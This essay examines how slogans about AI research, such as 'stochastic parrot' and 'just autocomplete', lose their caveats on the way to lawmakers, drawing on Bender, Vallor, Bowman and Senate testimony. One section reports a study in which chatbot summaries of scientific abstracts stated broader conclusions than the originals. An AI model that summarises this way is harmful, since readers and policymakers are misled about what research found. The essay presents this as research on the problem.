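# Slogans about AI research and what policymakers believe AI can do

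## How language models work and how findings lose their caveats

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, testified at a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on rules for artificial intelligence. In *Testimony of Sam Altman Before the US Senate*, he wrote that current AI models "operate similarly to auto-complete functions on modern smartphones", but on a much larger and more complex scale. The slogan "it's just autocomplete" keeps the comparison but omits the difference in scale.

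A slogan, in this context, is a short, unqualified sentence that stands in for a research finding. Deflating slogans present AI as less capable than its behaviour suggests. One example is "It is a stochastic parrot", from a 2021 phrase for a system that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Alarming slogans, such as "it taught itself chemistry", present AI as more capable, independent or dangerous than the finding showed. Researchers usually attach caveats to their findings, and the dispute over slogans is about what happens when lawmakers hear the slogan without the caveats.

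### Tokens, prediction and post-training

Most of these slogans are about large language models. Each model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called parameters. Engineers train it on large amounts of text, and it produces text one token at a time. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) explains that tokens include whole words, parts of words and single characters such as punctuation marks. A common word like "dog" is usually one token, and a rare word may break into several.

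The first stage of training consists of next-token prediction: given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023), in *Language Models*, a guide for lay readers, use the unfinished sentence "The dog ate the". Suppose, with invented numbers and only three candidates, that a model gives these probabilities:

| Candidate | Probability |
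|---|---|
| bone | 0.5 |
| food | 0.3 |
| homework | 0.2 |

The software then draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.5 selects "bone", one from 0.5 to 0.8 selects "food", and anything higher selects "homework". If the number is 0.62, the software adds "food" to the text and repeats the calculation from "The dog ate the food". A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the likeliest one. At temperature 0 it always picks the likeliest, here "bone". At any higher temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the three probabilities become 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105.

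The probabilities come from training. The model predicts each next token in existing text, and a loss function scores the error. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct token is already in it. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If the text in the example continues with "bone", the loss is −ln(0.5), about 0.69; if it continues with "homework", the loss is −ln(0.2), about 1.61. An automatic procedure then repeatedly shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Serrano and colleagues compare this to hiking in the mountains at night without a light, feeling for the steepest way down and taking one small step at a time.

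To predict text well, a model must learn more than grammar. "1501" and "1776" are equally fluent after "The Declaration of Independence was signed by the Second Continental Congress in the year", but only a model that has learned the date will favour "1776". People disagree about whether the training task nevertheless limits what a model can do.

A model fresh from this stage only continues text. It may answer a question, or it may follow the question with more questions. Shanahan describes one remedy from that period, in which developers put a hidden passage before the user's words, presenting what follows as a conversation with a clever and knowledgeable AI agent, so that the likeliest continuation is an answer. A more thorough remedy is post-training, which is further training that changes how the model behaves. In one form, people rate or compare the model's answers, and training makes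 the kind they prefer more probable. In another, a program checks answers that are plainly right or wrong, such as the result of a sum or code that has to run, and training reinforces those that pass. The finished model still produces one token at a time, but its probabilities no longer simply reflect how existing text tends to continue. Shanahan asks readers to distinguish the bare model from the product built around it, because people use "large language model" for both, and a witness who tells a committee what "AI" does could mean either.

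### From the paper to the committee room

A finding about a language model can be rewritten half a dozen times between the original paper and a legislative report. Researchers condense their paper into an abstract. A press office turns the abstract into a press release, and a journalist or editor turns that into a headline. An expert witness includes some version of the finding in a statement to a committee. A lawmaker uses it in a question or speech, and committee staff may write it into a report. A finding can skip steps, and each person may have seen only the version just before their own.

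The official record of the May 2023 hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows the later steps in this process. Besides the spoken testimony, it contains the witnesses' prepared statements, the senators' written follow-up questions, the replies, and documents from outside groups. One such document, a report from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, begins on page 190, and the next item begins on page 1456. A slogan is much easier to repeat than a report of that length. Senators also passed on remarks from people who were not at the hearing. Josh Hawley repeated a comparison with the invention of the internet that he had heard the night before from a psychiatry researcher. Richard Durbin cited unnamed "experts in the field" for the view that AI is a qualitative change in technology, not just a quantitative one.

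The British route looks similar. In July 2023 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee called for written evidence on large language models, as Computer Weekly reported, and then heard expert witnesses. Its publications page lists a session with the AI companies Google DeepMind and Aleph Alpha on 21 November 2023. The House debated the committee's report on 21 November 2024. In the speech *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (Kamall, 2024), Lord Kamall, a member of the committee, repeated what "an AI expert" had said in conversation, that all of a model's output, accurate or not, "could be considered an hallucination" because the model has no real knowledge or intelligence. He concluded that people should be wary of trusting such systems with automated decisions.

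Shanahan had argued for something close to the expert's remark, but with many more conditions. Shanahan says a bare model does not "really" know that Burundi lies south of Rwanda, because it cannot test its words against anything outside them, though it does *encode* such knowledge in the sense that an encyclopedia does. Shanahan also explicitly leaves open whether some system built on a language model could one day deserve words like "belief". The phrase "no real knowledge" omits all of this. Kamall's expert may never have read Shanahan, so the comparison does not show where the remark came from.

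The caveat that disappears most easily is probably what a paper means by a word such as "knows", "understands" or "reasons", because listeners can substitute the everyday meaning. People also tend to drop the model's name, turning a result about one system into a result about "AI". They drop the date with it, which matters because a developer may have replaced the tested model before the paper is published.

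Findings also depend on the task tested. Serrano and colleagues give the example of a program that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. It may fail on reviews of electric toothbrushes, because "runs for a long time" is praise for a toothbrush and often a complaint about a film. A score on film reviews, high or low, therefore doesn't establish how well the program would do on other reviews, so dropping this caveat can feed both deflating and alarming slogans.

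### Measurements of the loss

Some of the strengthening happens inside the paper itself. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a language model rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly each of about 14,000 articles stated its main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. The discussion was the most cautious of the three in six of the eight journals, including one on electronics, but not in the general journals for the humanities and the social sciences. All eight journals came from one publisher, and one model did all the rating. Thelwall used a model to learn how a model would read the claims, so human readers might see smaller differences, or none.

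The best-known evidence on the next two steps, the press release and the news story, comes from medicine. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) covered all 462 press releases on health-related studies that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, together with the papers behind them and 668 news stories. Coders compared each release and story with the paper and looked for three kinds of inflation: more direct advice to readers, stronger claims of cause from research that found only a correlation, and conclusions about people from work on animals, cells or simulations. A second coder repeated about a quarter of the work and agreed in 91% of cases.

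| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated after such a release | News that exaggerated after a sober release | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% (85 of 213) | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| Cause from correlation | 33% (60 of 182) | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| Humans from non-human studies | 36% (38 of 105) | 86% | 10% | 56 |

The last column compares odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 81% gives odds of about 4.3 and 18% gives about 0.22, so the first odds are roughly 20 times the second, although 81% is only four and a half times 18%. In the first column, the 40% is a share of the 213 releases for which the paper, the release or the news gave some advice. As a share of all 462 releases, it would be 18%. The paper's abstract gives the figure as a share of "the press releases",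 and the narrower base appears in the methods section instead.

Sumner and colleagues put most of the responsibility on scientists, who normally approve the press releases about their work. They found that caveats were rare in the releases, and saw no sign that including one made a study less likely to be covered. Releases that carried a caveat on a causal claim made the news somewhat more often than the others (69% against 51%), but the numbers were small and the difference could be due to chance. The study was observational, so a paper that lends itself to hype could have led the press officer and the journalist to exaggerate independently. A follow-up, *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, reported that the rate of causal overstatement in releases was 28% in 2014 and 13% in 2015, after Sumner and colleagues had published. The margins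 of error are wide and overlap, and exaggeration in the news did not fall significantly.

People now ask chatbots to summarise research. For *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, of which 4,300 were of abstracts from leading medical and general science journals and 600 were of full-length medical articles. Two coders marked whether each original and each summary contained any of three types of broad conclusion: a statement about a whole category with no quantity attached, a result in the present tense where the past tense would have limited it to the sample, or a recommendation to act. Summaries can lose a study's details. For example, a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide reported that two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people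 with type 2 diabetes, without affecting body mass index. Meta's model LLaMA 3.3 70B summarised this as "an effective and safe treatment option" for blood sugar control in such patients.

Summaries from six of the ten models had broad conclusions significantly more often than the abstracts did. For three of the models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, the excess ranged from 26% to 73%. The 73% figure is for LLaMA, which wrote 93 summaries with a broad conclusion by the coders' definition, compared with 20 of the 100 medical abstracts. LLaMA had been instructed not to introduce inaccuracies in those summaries. Across the models, that instruction roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. A temperature of 0 cut the odds by 76% compared with 0.7. Summaries from Anthropic's Claude models and the older GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from the originals.

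Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three of the models with specialists who summarise medical articles for other doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of containing a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the specialists'. They suggest that this is because human raters in post-training reward confident, widely applicable answers, but they did not test this explanation.

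Peters and Chin-Yee measured departure from the original wording, but did not judge whether the broader claim was true. Most of the material was medical, and they tested the newest models in their study in March 2025, several model generations ago. A broad statement is not always misleading, but Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) warn in *Generics in science communication* that an unquantified sentence like "statins reduce cardiovascular events" invites overgeneralisation, especially when different audiences read it differently.

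Coverage of the study overgeneralized its findings, the same fault the study had found in chatbots' summaries. Utrecht University's press release, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, opened by saying that language models produce inaccurate conclusions "in up to 73 per cent of the cases". That figure came from one model, under one prompt, on 100 medical abstracts, and the release used "inaccurate" where the study had found conclusions "broader than the original". Live Science then published *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, which began with the claim that language models become less "intelligent" with each new version, though nobody had measured this. The story also applied the fivefold comparison with human experts to all 4,900 summaries, when it rested on 600. Both texts mentioned the good results for Claude further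 down, which restored part of the missing context, but somebody preparing a question for a hearing might not read that far.

The evidence from Sumner and colleagues and from Peters and Chin-Yee covers papers, press releases, news and machine summaries. Neither group studied AI policy, and their evidence does not cover witness statements, lawmakers' questions or committee reports. Applying it to AI slogans is therefore an argument from analogy. The analogy is reasonable for the early steps, where universities and newspapers handle AI research much as they handle medicine, but weaker for the later ones.

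Legislatures have some of the same weak points. In an opinion piece, *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) argues that Congress should rebuild the in-house team of technology advisers it lost in 1995. In *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*, McDaniel (2026) reported for NPR that Senate offices are allowed to use chatbots like ChatGPT, but not the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate over AI safety. Staff who use a chatbot to summarise a research paper add another rewriting of the kind Peters and Chin-Yee tested, though with newer models, which may do it better or worse.

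Whether slogans have misled lawmakers depends on four questions, each of which needs different evidence. The first is whether the slogan follows from the research, which researchers can settle by reading the papers and testing models. The second is whether lawmakers heard it, which can be checked in transcripts and committee reports. The third is whether they believed it. Surveys and experiments would be better evidence of this than transcripts, because politicians may repeat claims they doubt or never mention ones they believe. The fourth is whether the slogan changed a decision about safety. Showing this would require finding a law, budget or test requirement that would have been different if lawmakers had heard the caveats along with the claim.

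## The case that deflating slogans are accurate and protect lawmakers from hype

Sam Altman compared AI models to autocomplete in the Senate. Five months later, Emily Bender, a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, similarly told two House subcommittees that ChatGPT's "only task" is to keep producing a likely next word (*Written Testimony of Emily M. Bender*, 2023). Altman had qualified his comparison by mentioning scale, while Bender added that the models fool people.

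Those who share Bender's view think deflating slogans correct an exaggeration. Fluent text makes people imagine a mind behind it, and companies profit when they do. A lawmaker who pictures a thinking machine may forget to ask who built the software and who is responsible for its mistakes.

On this account, the exaggeration starts with the name. John McCarthy and three colleagues coined "artificial intelligence" in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that it was a marketing term even then, grouping unrelated problems under a name that appealed to funders. People now apply it to programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, match photographs of faces or write text, and the shared label suggests that one technology does them all. Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, advise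 writers to describe a system by what people use it for and to present those people as the ones who act. For example, "the AI rejected her application" would become "the bank used software to reject her application".

### Meaning, form and the octopus

Bender's technical case is older than ChatGPT. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) objected to colleagues who described language models as "understanding" language. According to the essay *To Dissect an Octopus*, the dispute had begun two years earlier with a blog post and a long argument on Twitter.

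Bender and Koller use "form" for whatever a reader or listener can observe of language, such as letters, sounds or bytes. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside it, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is an intent that a speaker can convey with e. Understanding e means working out i. A model trained only on text is given many expressions but no intents, so they conclude that it has no way to learn meaning. They call this an a priori argument. It rests on reasoning about what the training data contains, not on test scores.

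Their illustration has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. Then O cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. It handles small talk well, and when A describes a home-made coconut catapult, the kind of praise B used to send is a good enough reply. Later, a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. O can't help, because it has never connected the words "bear" or "stick" with anything in the world.

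The argument's reach depends partly on how meaning is defined. The humanities essay *mapping latent spaces* replies that scholars in historical research regularly find meaning in nursery rhymes, folktale motifs and other patterns that never had a single author with a clear purpose. If meaning doesn't require intent, text may carry more of it than Bender and Koller allow.

The word "only" also limits the argument to systems trained on form alone. The argument's implications are less clear for a model also trained on images, people's ratings of its answers or the results of running code. The octopus is a poor guide to what a given model will get wrong, because it learned from two people's messages, while a chatbot's training text mentions bears and sticks many times. Good advice from a chatbot about bears therefore wouldn't refute the argument.

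### The costs of larger models

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (who signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell") used the argument about form for a different purpose. The paper's subtitle is "Can Language Models Be Too Big?", and most of it is about the harms of the race to build larger models and who suffers them. Gebru and Mitchell had worked at Google, and their departures made the paper famous. Bender says that Google fired them; Google described Gebru's departure as a resignation.

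"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" begins with energy and money. It cites an estimate that one training project emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. That project included an automated search through possible model designs, so the figure doesn't represent an ordinary training run. According to the paper, training the language model BERT once took about as much energy as a flight across America. It asks whether it is fair for people in the Maldives to bear the environmental harm of English-language models when nobody builds similar ones for Dhivehi, the language spoken there. High costs also shut poorer researchers out of the field.

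"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also warns that training data has grown too large for anyone to check. The developers of GPT-2 gathered web pages that Reddit users had linked to. A 2016 survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Filtering can skew the text further. The makers of another dataset discarded every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, mostly sexual ones, which removes pornography but also weakens the influence of sites built by and for LGBTQ people. The paper recommends collecting only as much text as developers have the resources to document.

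Work on language models also takes up researchers' time. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" reported that about 26% of a sample of papers from three leading conferences since 2018 cited BERT. It doubted that all this work on beating tests of understanding brought anyone closer to a machine that understood.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" defines a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities about how the forms combine and "without any reference to meaning". The danger arises because readers take fluent text for the words of someone accountable for it. Biased output can reinforce stereotypes, and extremists could fill a recruitment forum with imaginary sympathisers. Fluent mistranslations can go unnoticed, as when Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software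 translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them". People can also extract personal information that a model has memorised.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" lists four kinds of problem in its conclusion: environmental damage, expense, lost opportunities for other research, and harm from text that people mistake for a person's words. Undocumented training data could count as a fifth. None of these problems is that the models can do too little. Some of the harms would probably grow as the models improved, because readers would have less reason to suspect better prose.

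"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" discusses limits of ability mainly in the section on misdirected research and the passage that defines the parrot. It says there that "no actual language understanding is taking place" and that models succeed only at tasks that a system can approach by manipulating form, but it doesn't list those tasks. Besides the argument from Bender and Koller, it cites studies in which researchers removed accidental clues from test questions and so exposed the models' reliance on them. These studies show how particular models passed particular tests, but they can't establish that every later model will work the same way. Samuel Bowman, an AI researcher, has criticised how people cite these studies. The paper's plainest forecast of a lasting limit is in a footnote, which says that automatic captions "likely may never be good enough" to replace human ones.

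Supporters of the paper say that its warnings have come true. The organisers of *Stochastic Parrots Day* (2023), an event run by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, wrote on the event page that many of the harms in the paper, and others, had since occurred. One of their two examples, an engineer who claimed that chatbots were sentient, fits the paper closely because he read a mind into fluent text. The paper had not emphasised the other, the exploitation of workers who filter hateful content.

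### Bender's testimony, step by step

In October 2023 Bender had to fit this case into five pages for lawmakers, and she gave its parts different weight. She now described how ChatGPT works near the start, and much of what followed depended on that description.

Bender first asked the subcommittees to say "automation" instead of "AI", because the word prompts useful questions about what a company is automating, who benefits, how well the system works for that purpose, and which existing rules apply. She then explained that ChatGPT models its training text and repeatedly produces a likely next word. Its output comes "without any commitment to its contents", she said, and nobody is currently accountable for it.

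People who read or hear language instinctively imagine a speaker and work out what that speaker meant. Until recently this was safe, because coherent text came from people. Bender compared ChatGPT to the Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives stock answers to questions. Players soon learn to ask it only yes-or-no questions, because "Signs point to yes" makes no sense as an answer to "What should I have for lunch?" ChatGPT's users similarly frame their prompts, without noticing, so that the continuation will read as an answer. Computer code strengthens the illusion. A person who writes a program reasons about a problem, so a machine that turns English into code seems to have reasoned too, when on Bender's account it has translated one kind of text into another.

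Bender then turned to policy, warning that people who overlook their own part in making sense of the output "can end up concerned with fantasy scenarios". She called talk of malevolent, autonomous machines "a deflection and a distraction" because it places the potential for harm in the technology rather than in people's choices, and draws attention away from harms that are already occurring. She listed seven of these harms, including discrimination in housing and the justice system, surveillance, and the replacement of skilled jobs with insecure gig work. Each step in her argument is a different kind of claim and needs different evidence.

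| Step in the testimony | Kind of claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's only task is to produce a likely next word | Technical | How developers trained the model, and tests of what it can do |
| Readers supply the meaning and imagine a speaker | Human psychology | Experiments with readers |
| This mistake leads people to fear fantasy scenarios | Human psychology, with a technical premise | The reasons that worried people give |
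| Such fears shift blame from people to machines | Policy | Who pays or loses under current law |
| Such fears draw attention from present harms | Policy, with a factual premise about attention | Experiments and records of what legislators do |

The psychological step about readers is the strongest, because it doesn't depend on how the software works. People would imagine a speaker behind fluent text whether or not the machine understood any of it. So their impression that ChatGPT understands is only weak evidence of understanding, though it isn't evidence against it.

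The technical step is accurate about how ChatGPT produces text, one token after another, but less accurate about where the probabilities come from. Bender said that the words were likely "according to the distributions in its training text", although OpenAI's post-training had also changed the probabilities. Bender and her co-authors had partly anticipated this objection in a footnote to their 2021 paper. They considered larger systems that guide a language model towards certain styles or topics, and replied that guidance isn't the same as communicative intent. They suggested that one way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the system, or the organisation deploying it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. That test has little to do with engineering, since Congress could make OpenAI answerable for ChatGPT's statements without anyone changing the model's parameters.

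### Vallor's political argument

On 8 November 2023, three weeks after Bender's testimony, Vallor (2023) gave a Senate committee an argument for similar priorities that doesn't depend on how language models work. *Testimony of Prof. Shannon Vallor* starts from the democratic principle that it is unjustifiable to subject free people to powers that determine their basic liberties and opportunities if they can't see those powers, have no say over them and can't constrain them. Vallor argued that some uses of AI now exercise this kind of power, so lawmakers should govern those uses, whether the system is a crude scoring formula or a machine more intelligent than its makers.

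Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, said that several AI companies had cut their ethics and safety teams in 2022 and 2023. Some of the same companies then sought government and philanthropic money to study the long-term dangers of future models, while commercial AI leaders warned that regulation would slow their efforts to protect everyone. "This problem is not scientific or technical. It is political," Vallor told the senators, and quoted John Locke on people who guard against polecats and foxes but think it safe to be devoured by lions. She compared the companies to a dog whose owner never put it on a leash, and blamed governments for failing to set the right incentives.

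Vallor also gave examples of hype. In 2015 many people expected IBM's Watson for Health soon to outperform doctors, but it failed within a few years. The company Cruise ran "driverless" taxis that needed remote human help every few miles, as the New York Times had reported the week before. Neither example involved a language model, so the slogan "it only predicts the next word" would not have better prepared a lawmaker for them. Questions like Bender's about how well the automation works would have helped more. A general habit of disbelief could also lead lawmakers to overlook advances in areas such as protein research and flood forecasting, which Vallor credits to AI in footnotes.

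Vallor agreed with much of Bender's position on existential risk. She believes that many claims about AI destroying humanity are "wildly exaggerated and scientifically unsound". But she declined to argue the point before the committee, because AI might weaken people's ability to manage nuclear, climate and biological dangers. If AI does gravely threaten humanity, she said, the worst response would be to accept that nobody can govern it. She cited steamboats as a precedent. Their engines blew up in ways that experts often couldn't predict or fully explain, but the federal government began regulating them in 1838 and spent decades getting the rules right.

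Vallor also argued that limited AI systems can be dangerous, although people often conclude otherwise from deflating slogans. She thought the danger comes mostly from weakened democratic institutions, which limited systems can also damage. She called optimists like Yann LeCun, then at Meta, mistaken. LeCun had argued that today's AI tools pose no grave threat because they are unlikely to lead to human-level general intelligence. Vallor asked Congress to require assessments of a system's effect on fundamental rights before its release, independent audits of high-risk systems throughout their use, and better ways for people harmed to contest decisions and obtain redress.

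### What became of the phrase

By 2026 people were using "stochastic parrot" without referring to the paper. In May, Bender described how its use on social media had changed in *Stochastic Parrots*, a blog post of "frequently unasked questions". At first most people who wrote the phrase were referring to the paper. Then people who had read the paper began to call language models stochastic parrots. Eventually "the phrase outran the paper", Bender wrote, as others started using it as a name for the models. Caveats are lost in a similar way between a study and a headline, except that here the memorable phrase came from the paper itself. Someone who knows only the phrase learns the paper's claim about meaning but not its points about carbon, the training data and the arrested man.

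Bender and others have returned to the "stochastic parrot" metaphor. Salvaggio (2026), in a close reading of the original passage, calls the parrot "an increasingly contested analogy" and links to an update by Mitchell, titled to the effect that AI is not a stochastic parrot. Bender, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Unsafe AI for Education*, discuss it as a metaphor that has shaped how the public and educators talk about language models.

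The argument about power has lasted better than the wording. In October 2026, the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026), known in English as The Paper, published an interview with Gebru under a headline warning that companies must not use "models out of control" as an excuse to escape responsibility. AI executives had spent weeks warning that their products could be destructive, and Donald Trump and several of their companies had just signed voluntary safety standards. The next month, Duran (2026) introduced another interview, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, by asking whether the "apocalyptic storyline" is a marketing scheme to seize resources and consolidate power. Bender has not softened either. In the notes to *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast*, an episode of the podcast she presents with Alex Hanna, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 (2026) accuses leading Democrats of growing closer to the technology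 industry and to "AI safety" "grifters".

### Which conclusions need the technical premise

Bender's remedies would be reasonable even if she were wrong about the technology and language models understood text in some full sense. She asked for disclosure whenever people encounter synthetic text or automated decisions, documentation of training data and performance, clear accountability for outputs, recourse for people harmed by automated systems, and public funding for research on technology's social effects. If a bank's software rejects an applicant, the applicant needs an explanation and a way to appeal, however the software works. Many of the harms on her list, such as face recognition used for surveillance or automated cuts to social benefits, need not involve a language model.

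Bender's dismissal of existential risk is different because it depends partly on the technical premise that the model doesn't understand. Even if that premise is true, it shows that the danger is imaginary only if a machine must understand what it is doing before it can do great harm. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) gives reason to doubt this. It describes systems with no grasp of meaning that could spread extremism and get an innocent man jailed. Those harms are far smaller than extinction, and people played a large part in each, but they show that a lack of understanding doesn't by itself make a system safe.

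Bender also chose an easily dismissed version of the fear when she described existential risk as "the idea that the 'AI' might become sentient and turn on us". Vallor, who was just as hard on the companies, told the Senate that none of the AI leaders she was criticising claimed their systems were sentient. She named Altman and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has written about catastrophic risks from AI. Evidence that ChatGPT isn't sentient would therefore not rebut their concerns.

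The charge of deflection rests on the claim that computer programs can't take responsibility, so it doesn't depend on any view about how models work. But it is an objection to one way of talking about existential risk, not to the claim that the risk is real. Someone who fears that a company will build an uncontrollable system can still hold its executives responsible for building it. The charge of distraction is a claim about how people divide their attention, and later experiments have tested it.

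Bender's side can reasonably answer that Congress can't investigate every danger somebody can imagine, and that knowing how a machine works helps lawmakers judge which dangers are likely. The fact that a model is trained to predict the next token is evidence for that judgment, and how much it should count depends on how much the training task limits what the model can do. A lawmaker could also adopt all five of Bender's remedies and still require safety tests for the most capable models.

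## The case that deflating slogans understate AI and leave governments unprepared

*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) argued that researchers who try to correct hype often overshoot. It appeared later in the same year as the "stochastic parrots" paper by Bender and her co-authors. Samuel Bowman, then at New York University, was writing for other specialists in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. He used "underclaiming" to mean scholarly claims which imply that the best systems are much less capable than they are. The paper was the first full statement of the view that playing AI down also does harm.

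### Old failures cited as current ones

Bowman's best-documented case began with a good piece of research. SQuAD is a test in which a program reads a passage and answers questions about it. In 2017 two researchers, Jia and Liang, showed that a simple algorithm could add distracting text to the passages and fool many of the best programs, though not people. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how far the words of the program's answer overlap with those of the correct one. Bowman put the 2017 results beside those of two later programs:

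| Program | Year | Original test | First altered test | Second altered test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet (several copies combined) | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

Two years of progress roughly halved the errors on both altered tests. The shortfall from a perfect score fell from 61 points to 31 on the first and from 50 to 23 on the second. XLNet still scored 20 points lower on one altered test and 12 points lower on the other than it did on the original.

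Researchers nevertheless kept citing the 2017 result as if it described current systems. Bowman quotes an award-winning 2020 paper by Tal Linzen, which used the result to support the claim that "current deep learning systems" behave unpredictably, and unlike humans, on unfamiliar cases. That may have been true of the systems of 2020, but a test of 2017 programs couldn't show it.

Finding a system's weaknesses also takes longer than announcing its strengths. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers that analysed language models at a 2021 conference. None studied a model newer than summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, which Google had released in autumn 2018. The median gap between a model's release and the paper about its limits was nearly three years. A similar check at another conference later that year found a median of two years. Ten papers are a small sample, but they came from the part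 of the field that studies what models can't do.

Bowman accepted that careful analysis takes time and that older models make it easier to reproduce earlier results. He was more critical of the five papers that studied only BERT, because newer models such as DeBERTa had nearly the same design and the researchers could usually have run the same analysis on them too. The choice of model could completely change the conclusion. On one test of common sense, which requires working out what a pronoun refers to, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa got 96% right. Anyone who reads across this research is comparing the successes of the newest systems with the failures of an earlier generation, and may decide that the successes can't be real.

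### Arguments about meaning and tests built to be failed

Some citations were misleading for reasons other than the age of the cited work. Bowman called Bender and Koller's central claim, that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning, "sound and important" under some definitions of meaning. He objected to how other researchers used it, because the claim doesn't imply anything about how well a model will perform a task that consists entirely of text. A translation program could build a detailed internal model of the world from language alone and consult it for every sentence, and it would still count as working without meaning under Bender and Koller's definition.

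Several authors who cited Bender and Koller misread their argument. One group cited them for the statement that researchers had "found" language models exploiting biased patterns in tests, although their argument was a priori. Two other authors cited them as the motivation for a new training technique, but the model still learned from text alone, so the technique couldn't have helped if Bender and Koller were right.

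Bowman's third group of cases involved tests designed around a model's mistakes. Question-writers usually try questions on a chosen model and keep those it gets wrong. That model then scores zero on the finished test, and similar models score badly, whatever else they can do. People often disagree about the right answers to such questions, so someone could also build a test on which a careful human would score zero. These tests can help researchers compare models or find particular weaknesses, but a low score alone is almost no evidence of how able a model is.

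Bowman made a similar criticism of the studies on accidental clues cited in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". In one study, researchers filtered out the questions that weak models could answer. Bowman called it misleading to describe this as removing clues, because the filter can distort scores by any amount without revealing anything about the skill being tested. His criticism weakens that evidence but not the paper's other points.

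### Lost trust and poor preparation

Bowman thought that underclaiming did two kinds of damage, one of them to the critics' own cause. Suppose a company finds that using a language model to screen job applications saves a lot of time, and a researcher tells the managers that the model doesn't understand language. They can see that it works for their purposes, so they ignore the researcher's next warning, that the model discriminates, even if that warning is correct. Bowman thought this especially likely where the people who run a system are not the ones it hurts. The reasoning is plausible, but he gave no example of a company reacting this way.

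Slogans that understate AI also leave governments less prepared for it. Bowman expected language technology to improve for years and to disrupt education, medicine and law, while also making mass surveillance and misinformation more effective. Researchers can hardly persuade governments to plan for this while denying that the technology has made real progress. Bowman also summarised the arguments that highly capable AI could cause a catastrophe, which he thought inconclusive but said had survived straightforward attempts to refute them. An accurate account of what AI can do would give warning if the danger is real. It could also show that the fear rests on a misunderstanding, which could free the money spent on researching the danger for other uses and make heavy-handed regulation less likely.

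However, Bowman wrote that hype was no less real or harmful than before. He cited a prominent 2018 paper that greatly overstated the quality of machine translation by claiming that it matched human translators. He also thought hype was partly to blame for underclaiming, because it is rational to distrust impressive test scores when earlier ones have repeatedly led to disappointing products.

As a remedy, Bowman proposed that anyone reporting a model's failure should make clear what kind of model it was, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the testers had set out to trick it. He deliberately proposed no matching rule for successes. Developers try to keep a model's successes in the next generation and fix its failures, so claims that AI can do something tend to stay true for longer than claims that it can't.

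All of Bowman's cases concern researchers citing one another. These cases show that an adviser or a journalist could find misleading statements about AI's limits in respectable papers, but not that any lawmaker relied on one.

### Russell and Toner in the Senate

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, raised a related worry before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 25 July 2023. He said that engineers can inspect every number in a language model, but the models remain black boxes because "their internals are largely impossible to understand". He therefore distrusted confident verdicts either way on whether the models were intelligent. A team at Microsoft had reported "sparks" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Russell defines as machines that match or exceed people in every relevant respect, in OpenAI's GPT-4. Another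 team had called language models stochastic parrots. Russell said that a page from a book also displays intelligent words, and that nobody knew where the models lay between that page and an intelligent person.

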